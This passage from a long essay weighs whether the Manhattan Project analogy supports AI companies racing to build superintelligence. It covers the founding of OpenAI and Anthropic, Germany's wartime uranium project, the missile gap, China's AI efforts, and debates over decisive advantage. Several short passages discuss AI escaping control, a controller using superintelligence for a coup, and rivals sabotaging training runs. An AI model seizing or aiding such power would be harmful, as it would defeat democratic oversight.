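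His examples are reassuring partly because coal and cars do their damage slowly enough for people to respond. A superintelligence that escaped control might not leave time for that, as Amodei, who puts the chance of AI going very badly at up to 25 percent, would presumably point out. Still, Anthropic's staff invited him to speak, and he gave them a reason to doubt that they live at a uniquely decisive moment. Without that belief, the argument for building first is much less urgent.

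### Where else the argument could have come from

A separate literature on superintelligence had given developers reasons to care about being first. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good, a wartime codebreaker, argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it stayed under control. His paper opened with the claim that human survival depended on building one early, but he was thinking of the benefits and named no rival. Late in life he suspected he should have written "extinction" instead of "survival", and thought international competition would prevent anyone from stopping development.

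Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute that became MIRI, developed the idea in a 2008 paper on AI and global risk. He argued that if an AI could improve itself very quickly, the future might depend mainly on which AI reached that point first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the fullest case in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which explained how the first project to succeed might gain a decisive advantage. Bostrom also warned that a close race would tempt every competitor to put less effort into safety. His readers did not all give the advantage of being first and the danger of racing equal weight.

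The link between these writers and OpenAI is well documented. Musk recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter in August 2014 and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Altman praised the book on his blog in February 2015, three months before he wrote to Musk about Google. In February 2023 he said on Twitter that Yudkowsky had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was recalling events from eight years before and may have been partly teasing, since Yudkowsky had become one of OpenAI's fiercest critics. But he was a founder speaking directly about what caused the decision, and he did not mention the bomb.

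These writers knew the nuclear history. Yudkowsky used Fermi's Chicago reactor to explain how a process can change character once each step causes more than one further step. Bostrom compared the American and Soviet bomb programmes when he asked how large a lead the winner of a technology race usually has. So the bomb project may have influenced OpenAI's founders indirectly, through books about AI. This is plausible, but those books would have given them a theory of how the first superintelligence might dominate, and Szilard never had a comparable theory about the bomb.

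Musk has repeatedly said that he helped start OpenAI because of a quarrel with Larry Page, a Google founder who was then a close friend. By his account, Page was unconcerned about machines replacing people and called him a "speciesist" for preferring humans. The quarrel explains why Google in particular seemed a bad owner for AGI, which Altman's email did not. But the account is Musk's own, and he later sued OpenAI and had reasons to describe its founding as a rescue. The date is also uncertain. Walter Isaacson's biography puts an argument of this kind at a party in 2013, while the New York Times puts it at Musk's birthday party in the summer of 2015. If the later date is right, the quarrel came after Altman's email to Musk, though Musk and Page had probably disagreed about AI before then.

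The arguments about China owe more to the Cold War than to 1939. Amodei's plan for a coalition of democracies closely follows American policy after 1945. In the Bloomberg interview, he defended his company's work for the American military by saying that a stronger United States deters wars. Szilard's generation first made this argument for a counter-threat, but forty years of nuclear strategy made it so familiar that an educated American could learn it without reading any history of the bomb.

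Ordinary commercial rivalry may explain more than any of these ideas. Kim and Lesher wrote in *No, AI is most certainly not the new Manhattan Project* (July 2023) that a sense of duty had driven the nuclear scientists, whereas greed was driving the rise of AI. Greed doesn't fully explain OpenAI's beginnings, since its founders chose a nonprofit, although Altman did promise start-up-like pay. It fits the later years better, because a company with investors to repay and competitors releasing new models every few weeks has to keep building to survive, whatever its leaders think about Szilard.

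The founding of Anthropic seems to have come mostly from a dispute inside OpenAI. In a 2023 interview with Fortune, Amodei began his explanation with a group of colleagues who had worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3 and shared strong beliefs, the first being that larger models would keep improving. Three years later he told Bloomberg that he would not have left over safety disagreements alone. He said he left because he could not trust the company's leaders and had seen disturbing patterns of dishonesty. The build-first argument requires a worse actor to compete with, and in this account OpenAI's leaders fill that role. But Amodei had worked with them for years, so he probably did not need the example of Nazi Germany to distrust them.

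### Other lessons from the same history

A reader who admires Szilard could decide to keep dangerous results secret, as Amodei did with his memo. Katja Grace's study for MIRI shows that AI safety researchers were examining Szilard in 2015 for this kind of lesson. Secrecy would favour a small group that publishes little and does not release its best models. Anthropic began roughly that way and then became one of the world's largest sellers of AI.

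*Reflections on making the atomic bomb*, a reader's notes on Rhodes, opens by comparing Einstein's letter to Roosevelt with one that the Soviet physicist Georgi Flerov sent to Stalin in April 1942. Flerov had noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on fission, and guessed that they were working on a bomb. Withholding papers may have slowed the Germans, but it also helped alert the Soviet Union, which built the next bomb. The two letters also suggest an argument against racing, since scientists on both sides may be urging their governments to start at the same time.

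Bohr drew the opposite lesson from Szilard. He thought no state could keep a monopoly on the bomb for long, and in 1944 he urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about it before using it, so that the wartime allies could begin to discuss joint control. Churchill was hostile to the idea and nothing came of it. Rhodes connects Bohr's hope for an open world with the way scientists share their results and receive other people's in return. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer persuaded Groves that physicists could not make progress unless they could talk freely to one another, and Groves let them do so inside the fenced site. Bohr wanted states to have a similar freedom to see what the others were doing.

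OpenAI's leaders took up part of this idea in May 2023, when Altman, Brockman and Sutskever proposed that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, for projects working on superintelligence. The same people can therefore use nuclear history both to justify building powerful AI and to ask for outside inspection of it.

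Alta describes how Bohr, Szilard and the chemist James Franck voiced their fears in the spring of 1945. The petition from the project's Chicago laboratory, known as the Franck Report, argued that using the bomb without warning would lose the United States public support around the world and start an arms race. Scientists on the project also urged officials to consider what the country should do if Germany was beaten before the bomb was ready, the question that most directly challenges a builder. For an AI company, the equivalent would be to decide in advance what to do if its rival turned out to be far behind, or no worse than itself. Anthropic's founding arguments hardly addressed the question, though OpenAI's charter covered one such case.

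### How strong the evidence is at each company

The table separates what developers cited at the time from what they are known to have studied.

| Company and founding year | Bomb project cited when deciding | Known study of the bomb's history beforehand | Likely influence on the decision to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 2010 | No known case | No known case | Slight; there was no leading AGI laboratory to beat |
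| OpenAI, 2015 | Yes, as a way to organise the work | Not established; Altman and Musk had read Bostrom, who discusses it | Weak, and perhaps at second hand |
| Anthropic, 2021 | No known case | Very probably, by Amodei | Weak on the decision to build, stronger on secrecy |
| xAI, 2023 | No known case | Not established | Slight; Musk wanted an alternative to Google and OpenAI |

Someone may have had the bomb in mind even though no case is known. OpenAI's early emails are public only because its founders went to court, and no lawsuit has exposed Anthropic's founding correspondence in the same way. If a memo from 2020 about Szilard surfaced, it would considerably change the conclusion about Anthropic.

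On the present evidence, the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have started both companies even without the Manhattan Project. Altman would still have thought AI inevitable, read Bostrom and worried about Google. Amodei would still have believed in larger models and distrusted his employers. His reading about the project may have made him quicker to take the consequences of his work seriously, which could have affected how he ran Anthropic even if it did not lead him to found it.

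The Manhattan Project's influence is clearest outside the companies. Aschenbrenner named Szilard in 2024 while arguing for a race against China, and later that year the commission that advises Congress took the project as its model. Both openly used the precedent to persuade a government that had not yet decided. By then OpenAI was nine years old and Anthropic was three.

The companies' founders probably found the argument elsewhere, but the Manhattan Project can still influence later decisions. Someone who joins Anthropic today may read Rhodes before deciding whether to stay, and an official who thinks of AI as a second Manhattan Project may fund things that no company would have asked for in 2015. So it matters a great deal for these people whether the precedent supports the argument.

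## Whether the rival is really racing

When Einstein signed his letter in August 1939, Germany already had a uranium project, so Szilard was right to fear one. But for most of the war the Allies were racing against scientists who were not trying to build a bomb. The second premise, that a worse actor may get the technology first, can stop being true after a programme begins but before it spends most of its money.

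### The German uranium project

Germany started early. Ord judges that its project had moderate political support in 1939, a year before Britain's and two years before Japan's. That September the German Army's weapons office took charge of the research, called up leading physicists and took over the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin. The project had Hahn, who had discovered fission, and Werner Heisenberg, a founder of quantum mechanics. After Germany's conquests in 1940, it also had a large stock of Belgian uranium and the Norwegian plant that made most of the world's heavy water.

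In December 1939 Heisenberg reported to the German Army that highly enriched uranium-235 would make an explosive far stronger than any existing one. An Army report of February 1942 guessed that a bomb would need 10 to 100 kilograms of material, close to an American committee's guess of 2 to 100. The historian Mark Walker argues in *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989) that the two countries' scientists had reached similar results by then.

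The programmes diverged in 1942. The German advance had stalled outside Moscow in December 1941, and the German Army began to consider which research could help in the current war. It decided that uranium research could not, and handed most of the project to a civilian research council. In June Heisenberg told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that a bomb was possible in principle but would take years. Speer offered support and was surprised by how little the physicists asked for. Work continued on a modest scale, mainly towards a reactor.

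In *Are you really in a race?*, Belfield gives three reasons for Germany's decision not to pursue a wartime bomb. Speer and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Germany was short of raw materials and labour, which arms factories needed. And Heisenberg could not guarantee that fission would not ignite the atmosphere. Historians have good evidence for the first two reasons. The third comes from memoirs Speer wrote decades later, and was probably minor. Belfield also writes that Hitler made the decision in June 1942. But the Army had already given up on a wartime bomb by then, and Hitler seems to have heard about the subject only briefly.

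The German project employed perhaps a hundred scientists, many of them part-time, and cost about eight million marks, or two million dollars. The Manhattan Project cost roughly a thousand times as much, and at its peak it employed about one in every thousand Americans, by Ord's calculation. Germany built no large plant for separating isotopes and no reactor that could make plutonium.

German scientists also made technical mistakes. In Heidelberg in January 1941, Walther Bothe measured graphite incorrectly, probably because his sample was impure, and the error left the Germans dependent on heavy water. Saboteurs and Allied bombers then cut off the supply from Norway. Heisenberg long preferred to arrange the uranium in plates, although a competing German group got better results with cubes. Szilard had talked Fermi out of a similar layered design in 1939. Heisenberg's last reactor, in a cellar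 at Haigerloch in the spring of 1945, still could not sustain a chain reaction, more than two years after Fermi's had.

Ord adds that the Germans apparently never considered a bomb that used fast neutrons. That claim is hard to reconcile with the Army's estimate of 10 to 100 kilograms, and historians still argue about how well Heisenberg understood the weapon. These errors explain why he had no working reactor. They matter less to whether Germany was racing, because even a perfect reactor design would not have produced a bomb without factories, and nobody in Germany had ordered any.

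### What the German scientists said at Farm Hall

From July 1945 the British held ten of the German scientists for six months at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and recorded them with hidden microphones. The government kept the transcripts secret until 1992. When the scientists heard about Hiroshima on 6 August, Heisenberg at first refused to believe it. Hahn told his colleagues that they were all "second-raters" if the Americans had a uranium bomb. That night Heisenberg suggested that a bomb would need about a ton of uranium-235. He took about a week to work out a much better estimate.

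Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, the physicist Einstein had mentioned to Roosevelt, gave another explanation for the German physicists' failure to build a bomb. He said they had not wanted to succeed. Hahn did not believe him. Heisenberg said that in the spring of 1942 they would not have had the moral courage to ask the government for 120,000 men.

Thomas Powers later argued in *Heisenberg's War* that Heisenberg had deliberately held the project back, while the historian Paul Lawrence Rose argued that he had misunderstood the physics. The confused first calculation supports Rose's view, though Heisenberg may not have thought about the bomb for years. On either account, Germany was not racing to build a bomb after 1942.

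The transcripts also show that the Germans underestimated the Americans, as badly as the Americans had overestimated them. The Germans had assumed that if they could not build a bomb in time for the war, nobody could.

### What the Allies knew about Germany

The early reports gave the Allies good reason to worry. In the spring of 1941 Fritz Reiche, a refugee physicist, brought the United States a message from a colleague in Berlin that German physicists were under pressure to work on a bomb, that Heisenberg was trying to delay the work, and that the Americans should hurry. That September Heisenberg visited Bohr in occupied Copenhagen and left him believing that Germany was working seriously on atomic weapons.

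Other signs also suggested that Germany had no crash programme. Peierls checked German journals and university lecture lists and found most of the physicists in their usual places, teaching their usual subjects. By early 1944 British intelligence officers had largely concluded that Germany had no large-scale project. Groves was harder to convince. A well-hidden programme would also have left few traces, so he wanted physical evidence.

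He got it from Alsos, the intelligence mission he had sent into Europe behind the advancing armies. Its scientific head, the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, went through von Weizsäcker's papers in Strasbourg in late November 1944 and concluded that Germany had no bomb and could not build one soon. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, had heard much the same from a British colleague that autumn and left the project.

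Germany had therefore given up on a wartime bomb before Groves took command in September 1942, but he did not have proof of this until more than two years later. Most of the American spending fell between those dates. In the earlier test, q₀ was the chance that the rival would be first if America abstained. It had dropped sharply before the factories existed, but the people paying for them were still using the old figure.

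### The missile gap

Belfield concludes that the scientists were racing an opponent who was not racing them. He points out that Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union had no serious nuclear programmes during the war, and that the American bomb was never needed to deter Hitler from using one.

His second case is the missile gap of 1957–61, which he takes mainly from Daniel Ellsberg's memoir. Ellsberg was then an analyst at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. The Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched the Sputnik satellite in October. In November a panel advising President Eisenhower warned in the Gaither Report that the United States was falling behind.

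By the summer of 1958 the Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred ICBMs, perhaps as early as 1959 and almost certainly by 1960 or 1961. A force of that size could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground, leaving the United States unable to retaliate. Ellsberg and his colleagues believed this so firmly that he and another young analyst turned down RAND's generous pension plan because they did not expect to live to collect it.

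In 1961 new intelligence showed that the missile gap favored the United States. Ellsberg recalled a count of four Soviet ICBMs, all at one site, against about forty American ones. The declassified American estimate of September 1961 put the number of Soviet launchers at 10 to 25, so four may be too low, but both figures are far below several hundred.

The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Ellsberg realised that the analysts had been wrong about Soviet intentions as well as numbers. The Soviet Union had chosen not to build many more missiles, though it could have, in the only years when those missiles might have allowed a disarming first strike. Belfield thinks the scare brought the build-up of ICBMs forward by about five years.

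He adds two shorter cases. In the mid-1950s American intelligence expected hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers, and the United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500. The Soviet Union had 30 of the feared M-4 bombers in 1956 and only ever made 93, and they could not reach the mainland United States and return. In the 1970s the Soviet Union wrongly assumed that the United States was secretly violating the treaty banning biological weapons. Partly in response, it built the largest biological weapons programme in history, although President Nixon had ended the American one.

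Secrecy kept these errors from being corrected. During the missile scare, the US Army and Navy doubted the Air Force's numbers, but officials sidelined both services, and the government classified the 1961 estimate above Top Secret. Ellsberg came to think that his access to secret intelligence had misled him, because it gave him false estimates that outsiders could not check.

### Objections to Belfield's argument

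Belfield accepts that the scientists' fear was reasonable in 1939. One reader suggested that the United States and Germany had been in a race until 1942, so the right lesson was to keep checking whether the race was still on. Belfield answered that they had been in a race only to some extent, since Roosevelt did not approve serious funding until October 1941. The reader's lesson seems better than Belfield's demand for high confidence at the outset, because in 1940 neither side was making an all-out effort and either might have started one.

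Belfield's choice of examples is a bigger weakness. Stefan, a commenter, complained that Belfield had based his conclusions on two overestimates and mentioned underestimates only in passing. Belfield conceded that his essay could not show which mistake was more common. He had meant it as a cautionary tale that an AI researcher might remember when somebody announced a race.

The missile gap alone is a misleading guide, because the United States has also underestimated a rival. The best example is the first Soviet bomb. Belfield says that American officials expected it to take a decade. By July 1949 the CIA thought mid-1953 the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest possible one. It repeated these dates on 20 September, three weeks after the Soviet Union had tested its bomb.

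Belfield suspects that overestimates are more common, because governments under threat tend to be paranoid and military organisations get more money when the enemy looks strong. That seems plausible for the 1950s. But a country that believes it is far ahead may become complacent and underestimate how much a follower can learn by spying. American AI companies are ahead of China's and also benefit when politicians fear China, so overestimates and underestimates are both possible.

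### Google in 2015

Google was not close to AGI when Altman wrote to Musk about it. In February 2015 Google's DeepMind published a program that learned to play dozens of Atari video games from the pixels, but it had to train separately for each game. That October its AlphaGo program beat the European champion at the board game Go. No DeepMind system could hold a general conversation or write a working program on request. Eleven years later there was still no agreement that anyone had built AGI.

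This doesn't show that Altman's fear was foolish, because DeepMind had said openly that it wanted to build general intelligence and had more money and talent than any competitor. A single outcome also doesn't refute Musk's estimate of DeepMind's chances, which he put well below certainty. Unlike Germany after 1942, DeepMind really was trying to build the technology its rivals feared. But the rivals misjudged how soon it might succeed, so they had more time than they thought to look for alternatives to starting another laboratory.

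### The evidence that China is racing

Since the 2017 plan that caught Musk's attention, China's leaders have begun to mention general AI. In April 2023 the Communist Party's Politburo called for attention to its development. The March 2026 Five-Year Plan says the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

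Some of China's actions also suggest that it regards AI as strategic. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites the Bank of China's announcement of a trillion yuan (about $140 billion) in support for the AI industry, and a Reuters report that officials had told AI leaders, for security reasons, to avoid travelling to the United States. A government worried about losing secrets or experts might well give such advice whether or not it was racing to build powerful AI.

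Several Chinese companies are trying to build AGI. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI have all said so, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the goal after AGI was superintelligence. According to an assessment published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian research organisation, Chinese laboratories are "doggedly in pursuit" and could probably follow closely if an American one reached superintelligence. Its author doubts that being first would give the United States a lasting monopoly.

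Many people in Washington see a race between the United States and China. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes the countries as "locked in a contest" that will shape the balance of power for decades. In a Hoover Institution working paper (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson writes of two barely controlled races, one among perhaps a dozen companies at most and the other between the superpowers. But the Commission also says the two countries have different strategies, so they may not be racing towards the same thing.

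### The evidence against a Chinese sprint

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argues in his chapter "The Most Dangerous Fiction" that the story of a race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). He also wrote an article titled *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*.

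China's main AI policy, the AI+ Initiative, supports him. Transformer points out that it does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through industry and public services, much as an earlier policy did with the internet, and its most urgent goals are to strengthen the economy and cope with an ageing population. China's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a tool with many uses more than a machine that overtakes humanity. The Five-Year Plan promises only to "explore" paths to it, and does not commit the government to a particular method or date.

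Public documents are weaker evidence than they look, because a secret programme would not appear in them. Someone who read only the United States' published policies in 1943 would not have learned about Oak Ridge. The rival government's use of computing power is better evidence. Transformer reports no concerted move to centralise it, which a serious state effort to reach AGI by current methods would need.

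Rendall and colleagues add that neither country has imposed secrecy or technology controls like those of the nuclear arms race. They note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip sales, including for Nvidia's powerful H200, and a government that thought the first country to superintelligence would rule the world would not do that. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also deny that a race to AGI is under way, although they expect talk of a race could start one.

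These sceptics are not independent of one another. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote the later paper with a third author, and it relies on Ó hÉigeartaigh for its main claim about the race story. One of his co-authors wrote the Transformer article. But many of the people who say there is a race have a stake in it, since they sell AI or receive government contracts. Transformer recounts a New Yorker report that Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch.

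On the present evidence, some Chinese companies are racing to build AGI, while their government is competing hard in AI but not making an all-out effort to build AGI or superintelligence. Hitler's government also decided against an all-out effort to build a bomb in 1942, although it had a uranium project, leading scientists and raw materials, because it expected a bomb to come too late for the war. China's leaders have no such deadline and could still change their minds.

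### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into one index of capability. American companies have made every model at the top of its index since 2023, and Chinese models have reached the same level seven months later on average. The shortest delay was four months and the longest was 14.

In another Epoch AI comparison, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been about four months behind the best closed models since January 2026. Many leading open-weight models are Chinese, but the comparison groups models by how they are released rather than by country, so it does not show that China's delay has shrunk to four months.

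Stanford University's AI Index puts the United States and China closer together. Business Today (2026) quotes its finding that the performance gap "has effectively closed" and that the two countries have traded the lead several times since early 2025. By March 2026 the best American model was ahead by 2.7 percent. The gap was 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026).

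The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Two models may score nearly the same on a test even though the weaker one came out months later, especially if the test no longer distinguishes well between strong models. Epoch AI's estimate of the delay in months is more useful for judging who might be first. The delay also varies with each release. The newsletter writer scaling01 reported in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) that Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI announced in July, came third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

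A small gap does not by itself show that China is racing, because following is easier than leading. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that AI knowledge is "leaky". Developers can read each other's papers, hire each other's staff and use distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of a stronger one. Chinese companies also compete fiercely with one another for customers, so they would try to stay near the frontier even if their government had no interest in AGI.

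The investment figures fit this explanation. The Next Web reports that private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, or 23 times as much in the United States. The Chinese figure leaves out state money and much of what large companies such as Alibaba spend on their own data centres, so the real ratio is smaller. Still, China seems to have stayed within months of the leaders while spending much less.

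A large gap would not show that China was holding back, either. At the end of 1945 the Soviet Union was racing to build a bomb but was still almost four years from having one.

The second premise can also be true if the rival is not racing, because it requires only that a worse actor may be first. A company seven months behind could be first if every American developer stopped. This would be less likely if the company had kept up mainly by copying them, since it would then have to do the hardest research itself. People who use the gap to argue for racing need to show how much of China's progress would continue if the Americans slowed down, which the figures from Epoch AI and Stanford do not establish.

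### What would show a sprint

Belfield suggests watching whether top researchers stop publishing, where computing power is going and how much governments spend. His yardstick for a sprint is the Manhattan Project's peak share of national income, which would have been about $84 billion a year for the United States when he wrote in 2022. American private investment in AI is now more than three times that. But total AI spending includes chatbots, advertising and factory software, so the relevant amount is what goes into a concentrated effort to build AGI.

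*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes a similar watch on China, even though it is a plan for an American government project. An intelligence unit would estimate data centres' electricity use from grid data, track chip smuggling, and keep lists of the most important companies and researchers. The proposal notes that Western observers have overestimated Chinese AI before.

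The table compares what such a watch would have found in the two wartime programmes with what is publicly known about China.

| Sign of a sprint | United States, 1943 | Germany, 1943 | China, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state pays for one urgent goal | Yes, with top priority for materials | No, only modest research funds | Large sums for AI in general, but no known AGI programme |
| The state gathers the scarce resource | Yes, uranium and factories | No, research groups competed for uranium and heavy water | No known centralisation of computing power |
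| Leading scientists disappear from public work | Yes, many moved to secret sites | Mostly no | No general disappearance; companies still publish powerful models |

None of these signs is conclusive. A government could let its companies publish their ordinary models while a secret team worked on a better one. AI is also harder to count than missiles, as Rendall and colleagues point out, and tests of its capabilities are imprecise. A data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is training a superintelligence or running an online shop, whereas the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford had no civilian use that could have explained them.

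Computing power is probably the best sign to watch, because China has a shortage of advanced chips. A national AGI project would probably have to take many chips from Alibaba, DeepSeek and other companies that need them to serve paying customers. Those customers would notice worse service or delayed models, and foreign observers could look for the cause long before the project produced a result.

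## Whether being first keeps the danger away

The fourth premise of the build-first argument is that building prevents the danger or offsets it. The argument needs this premise even if a rival is racing and the safer builder wins. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 to August 1949. Germany, the rival it had feared, had surrendered before the first test. The monopoly ended when the Soviet Union, a wartime ally, tested a bomb.

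### How spying shortened the American monopoly

The Soviet Union had several informants inside the Manhattan Project. The most important was Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain and worked there with Peierls. He came to Los Alamos in 1944 with the British mission, and in June 1945 he gave a courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, an American who had joined the laboratory at 18, separately told Soviet intelligence about implosion. Lavrenty Beria, the secret police chief who ran the Soviet project, had his physicists copy the American design for their first test, although they were already working on a better one.

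In 1951 the congressional committee on atomic energy estimated that spies had saved the Soviet Union at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway later estimated that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without them. Fuchs could describe a bomb, but the Soviet Union also needed uranium, which it badly lacked in 1945, and its first reactor for making weapons plutonium did not start until June 1948. The spies help explain why the American monopoly lasted only four years, as Belfield says, but by Holloway's estimate perfect security would have extended it to six or seven years.

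The United States also gave information away by succeeding. Hiroshima proved that a bomb would work, which scientists in every country had doubted. Within a week the American government published a general account of the project's methods, and the Soviet Union printed a translation. Stalin ordered an all-out effort on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima. The American project made Germany less likely to get the bomb first, but it also gave the Soviet Union a reason to hurry and a design to copy.

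### What the monopoly obtained

James Byrnes, President Truman's secretary of state, hoped the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. But when they met in London in September 1945, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about the bomb and conceded nothing. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, though none of them could carry an atomic bomb. The Western allies supplied West Berlin by air for almost a year.

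The monopoly may still have had some effect. Soviet forces did not shoot down the supply planes, and Western European governments were readier to join an American alliance in 1949 because the United States had the bomb. But the Soviet Union was also exhausted and had strong reasons to avoid another large war, so it is hard to say how much the bomb contributed. The threat was also weaker than it looked, since the United States had only nine bombs in mid-1946 and 13 a year later.

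The United States could have kept its nuclear monopoly only by force. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recalls that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Scholars still dispute how far Russell meant to go beyond threats. Truman rejected preventive war. A decisive advantage stops a rival from catching up only if its owner is willing to use it to stop them, and a builder whose scruples make it safer may be unwilling.

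### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The American plan for international control began as a March 1946 report that Oppenheimer largely drafted. He and his colleagues proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant capable of making bomb material. Any such plant outside the authority's control would be a violation, so inspectors would not have to judge whether it was meant for power or weapons.

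Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations, added automatic punishment for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks within three months, and work out controls afterwards. He also insisted on keeping the veto. On 1 July, while the talks continued, the United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific.

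Each side asked the other to take the larger risk first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors and stopped its bomb work while the Americans still had bombs. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs without any way to check what Soviet laboratories were doing, though they would still have known how to build more.

Baruch's terms made agreement harder, but better terms might not have saved the plan. Stalin had started his crash programme to build a bomb ten months before Baruch spoke, and he seems to have wanted one whatever the Americans offered. In any case, the United States had the largest lead any country has had in a dangerous technology, and it still did not get an agreement to control it.

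### Peace between two nuclear powers

The best evidence that the bomb made the world safer comes from the period after the American monopoly ended. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could destroy each other, neither could expect to gain from a full-scale war. They confronted each other over Berlin again in 1961 and over Cuba in 1962, and backed down both times. Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones over Korea, but neither government let that fighting spread. The great powers had fought two world wars between 1914 and 1945, and Rhodes credits the bomb with the fall in war deaths that followed.

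The political scientist John Mueller thinks the memory of the Second World War would have kept the superpowers from starting a third even without nuclear weapons. That memory probably was a strong deterrent, but memories of the First World War had not prevented the Second, so the bomb very likely added to the deterrence. Rendall and colleagues warn against relying on nuclear deterrence indefinitely. They consider it statistically almost certain to fail in the long run, and think its success so far has made governments complacent.

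If deterrence did keep the peace, it did so because both the United States and the Soviet Union had the bomb. This supports Frisch and Peierls, who wanted a British bomb as a counter-threat, but a counter-threat does not require being first. It also deters only people who fear retaliation. If a rival lost control of a superintelligence, an American one would not deter it.

### The claim of decisive advantage

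Supporters of an AI race usually expect more from a lead than Truman got. Hendrycks and colleagues describe two levels of advantage. With the first, a state could subdue its rivals without disabling their nuclear weapons, for example by destroying their infrastructure with a cyberattack. With the second, it could escape nuclear retaliation by tracking every submarine and mobile launcher or by building an effective missile defence. The second would give it what they call a strategic monopoly.

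Nobody knows whether a superintelligence could do this. The political scientist James Fearon, whose work Rendall and colleagues discuss, argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. Submarines can change how they hide, and missiles can carry decoys. But governments might act on their fear of a disarming strike even if that fear was unfounded.

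Katzke and Futerman accept the claim of decisive advantage for the sake of argument and say that one consequence would be a higher risk of war. A rival might think it could limit an attack on American data centres to cyberweapons, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, and prefer that risk to permanent subjection. Better security would not remove the danger, because a rival that can't keep up by stealing the work has more reason to attack.

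Progress fast enough to make an advantage decisive would also make loss of control more likely. Engineers would have little time to develop new control methods, and methods tested on weaker systems might not work on more powerful ones.

The danger to democracy at home would come from whoever controlled the system. That might be one company, a project leader or a few security officials, and any of them could use it to carry out a coup. An American project that raced in secret would give voters and courts little chance to decide who should hold such power.

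A supporter of racing can escape these conclusions by expecting a smaller advantage, but then has less reason to race. This reply is weaker against someone who accepts all three dangers and thinks a Chinese victory would be worse still. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If the United States considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build. The earlier test also favors building, since 0.2 is greater than 0.1. But if an agreement could bring the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10 percent, restraint would be safer.

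### Sabotage before victory

Hendrycks and colleagues object to an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence because they think rivals would stop it before it succeeded. They picture a compound in the desert where the government has gathered the country's AI chips and best researchers, many of them Chinese nationals. Satellites would find it easily. China would have reason to disable it whether it expected the Americans to control the superintelligence or lose control of it.

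China could start by spying on the project and getting insiders or hackers to quietly sabotage the training. If that failed, it could openly attack the cooling systems or power supply, and then the data centre itself. Burying the computers would make construction take three to five times as long and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. It also would not keep out hackers. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They think it already exists, and want governments to keep it stable by agreeing not to fortify data centres, much as the superpowers limited missile defences in 1972.

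The comparison with nuclear deterrence has an important weakness. A missile launch is unmistakable, whereas a government would have to decide from incomplete intelligence when a rival's AI project had become intolerable. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough to stop such a project. They find it hard to imagine a state attacking a nuclear power over what looks like harmless research, though they think this could change if the rival's AI was visibly improving itself very fast.

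These doubts do not make a Manhattan Project safe, because sabotage could start a war even if it failed to stop the project. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose an open attempt at monopoly, but they still want the United States to compete. They recommend making more chips at home and using AI in the armed forces. Their co-author Wang is now building frontier AI at Meta.

### Two games

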